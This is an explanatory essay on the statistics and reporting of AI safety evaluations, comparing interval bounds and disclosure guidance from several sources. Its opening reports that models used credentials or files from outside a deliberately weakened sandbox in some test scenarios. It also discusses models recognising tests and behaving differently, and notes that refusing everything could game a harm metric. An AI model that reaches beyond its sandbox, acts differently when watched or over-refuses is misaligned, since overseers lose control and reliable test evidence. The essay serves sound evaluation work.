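Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in any reasonably sized test, since even with only 50 scenarios per model it would be nearly five times the standard error.

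The percentages alone are not enough to tell whether Mythos 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5, because that depends on the number of scenarios. If both models ran the same number of scenarios once each, there must have been at least 359 for the results to round to 3.1% and 3.3%. At 359, the counts would be 11 and 12, a difference of one scenario, and the two-sided 95% intervals would be 1.5% to 5.4% and 1.7% to 5.8%.

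Separating the two models would take a very large test. If results are independent, an observed gap of 0.2 percentage points becomes significant in a two-sided test at about 59,000 scenarios per model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size with a one-sided test, an evaluator would need about 96,000. Even if both models ran the same scenarios and Opus 5.5 failed every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed, the evaluator would need about 3,400 for the same chance of detection. Unless Anthropic ran thousands of scenarios, these results give no good reason to rank one model above the other.

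Accounting for test recognition could reverse the order of the two models. As an illustration, if awareness of being tested were as common here as in Anthropic's audits, and neither model failed when aware, the failure rates in the remaining scenarios would be 3.1% ÷ 0.57 = 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% ÷ 0.64 = 5.2% for Opus 5.5.

### What a report needs to state

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a model described as "safer than its predecessor" is one that scored better on a set of tests that someone built, and that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute.

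To check an upper bound and know what it covers, a reader needs the following:

| Information | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Target population, source of the prompts and any weights | Whether the bound applies to deployed use |
| Definition of a trial, number of trials and number of failures | The bound itself |
| Number of templates or scenarios, runs of each and assumed correlation | Whether the bound covers new scenarios |
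| Model version, instructions, tools, safeguards and sampling settings | Which system the bound describes |
| Definition of a failure, the judge and its measured errors | Whether flagged responses are real failures |
| Planned number of trials, stopping rule and discarded runs | Whether the stated confidence level is right |
| Interval method, confidence level, one or two sides, and any prior | Whether two bounds are comparable |
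| Signs that the model recognised the test | Whether tested behaviour predicts deployed behaviour |

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. It also proposes that evaluators share the context of use, the data, the model's settings, the exact version and instructions of any model used as a judge, the extent of human checks, and their relationship with the developer.

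The guidance is less accurate about what an interval means. In its example, a model scores 83% on 100 questions, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It describes this interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. But a second score also varies by chance, so it would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time. ISED also doesn't recommend a method, so an evaluator could follow its advice using the usual bell-curve formula, which is useless when a test finds no failures.

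OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim the test supports, the tested system and its tools, and the budget for each attempt. It also asks them to report any checks for problems such as the model recognizing that it is being tested, and how confirmed cases changed the score. Its list doesn't include the number of failures, the number of trials or an interval. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks for a precise statement of what counts as a pass or a fail, and also counts excessive refusal as a failure. A bound on harmful responses is easier to judge next to a refusal rate, because a model could pass by refusing everything.

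Kaur's template requires the most information of these. Besides the counts and the correlation, it includes the distance between the test prompts and each part of deployed use, the consistency of results across rewordings, and the success rate of attack types that the developer held back. Kaur says that a laboratory already has all the necessary data when it runs the evaluation. That is true of the counts, the number of templates and the stopping rule. It is doubtful for the held-back attacks and for another field in the template, the rate at which the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, because both require new experiments.

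Evaluators can reasonably keep some details secret. ISED advises against publishing test sets about weapons or cyberattacks, and suggests describing how the evaluator built and validated them instead. An evaluator can keep every prompt private and still publish the numbers of failures, trials and templates, because those numbers would be almost no help to an attacker.

If the 300 prompts in the running example are ten single-message variants of each of 30 templates, the report could give the 0.99% bound for those prompts and the 9.5% bound for the wider set of templates, and state the assumptions behind each. The results would not support any bound for long conversations or for attackers who write their own prompts.
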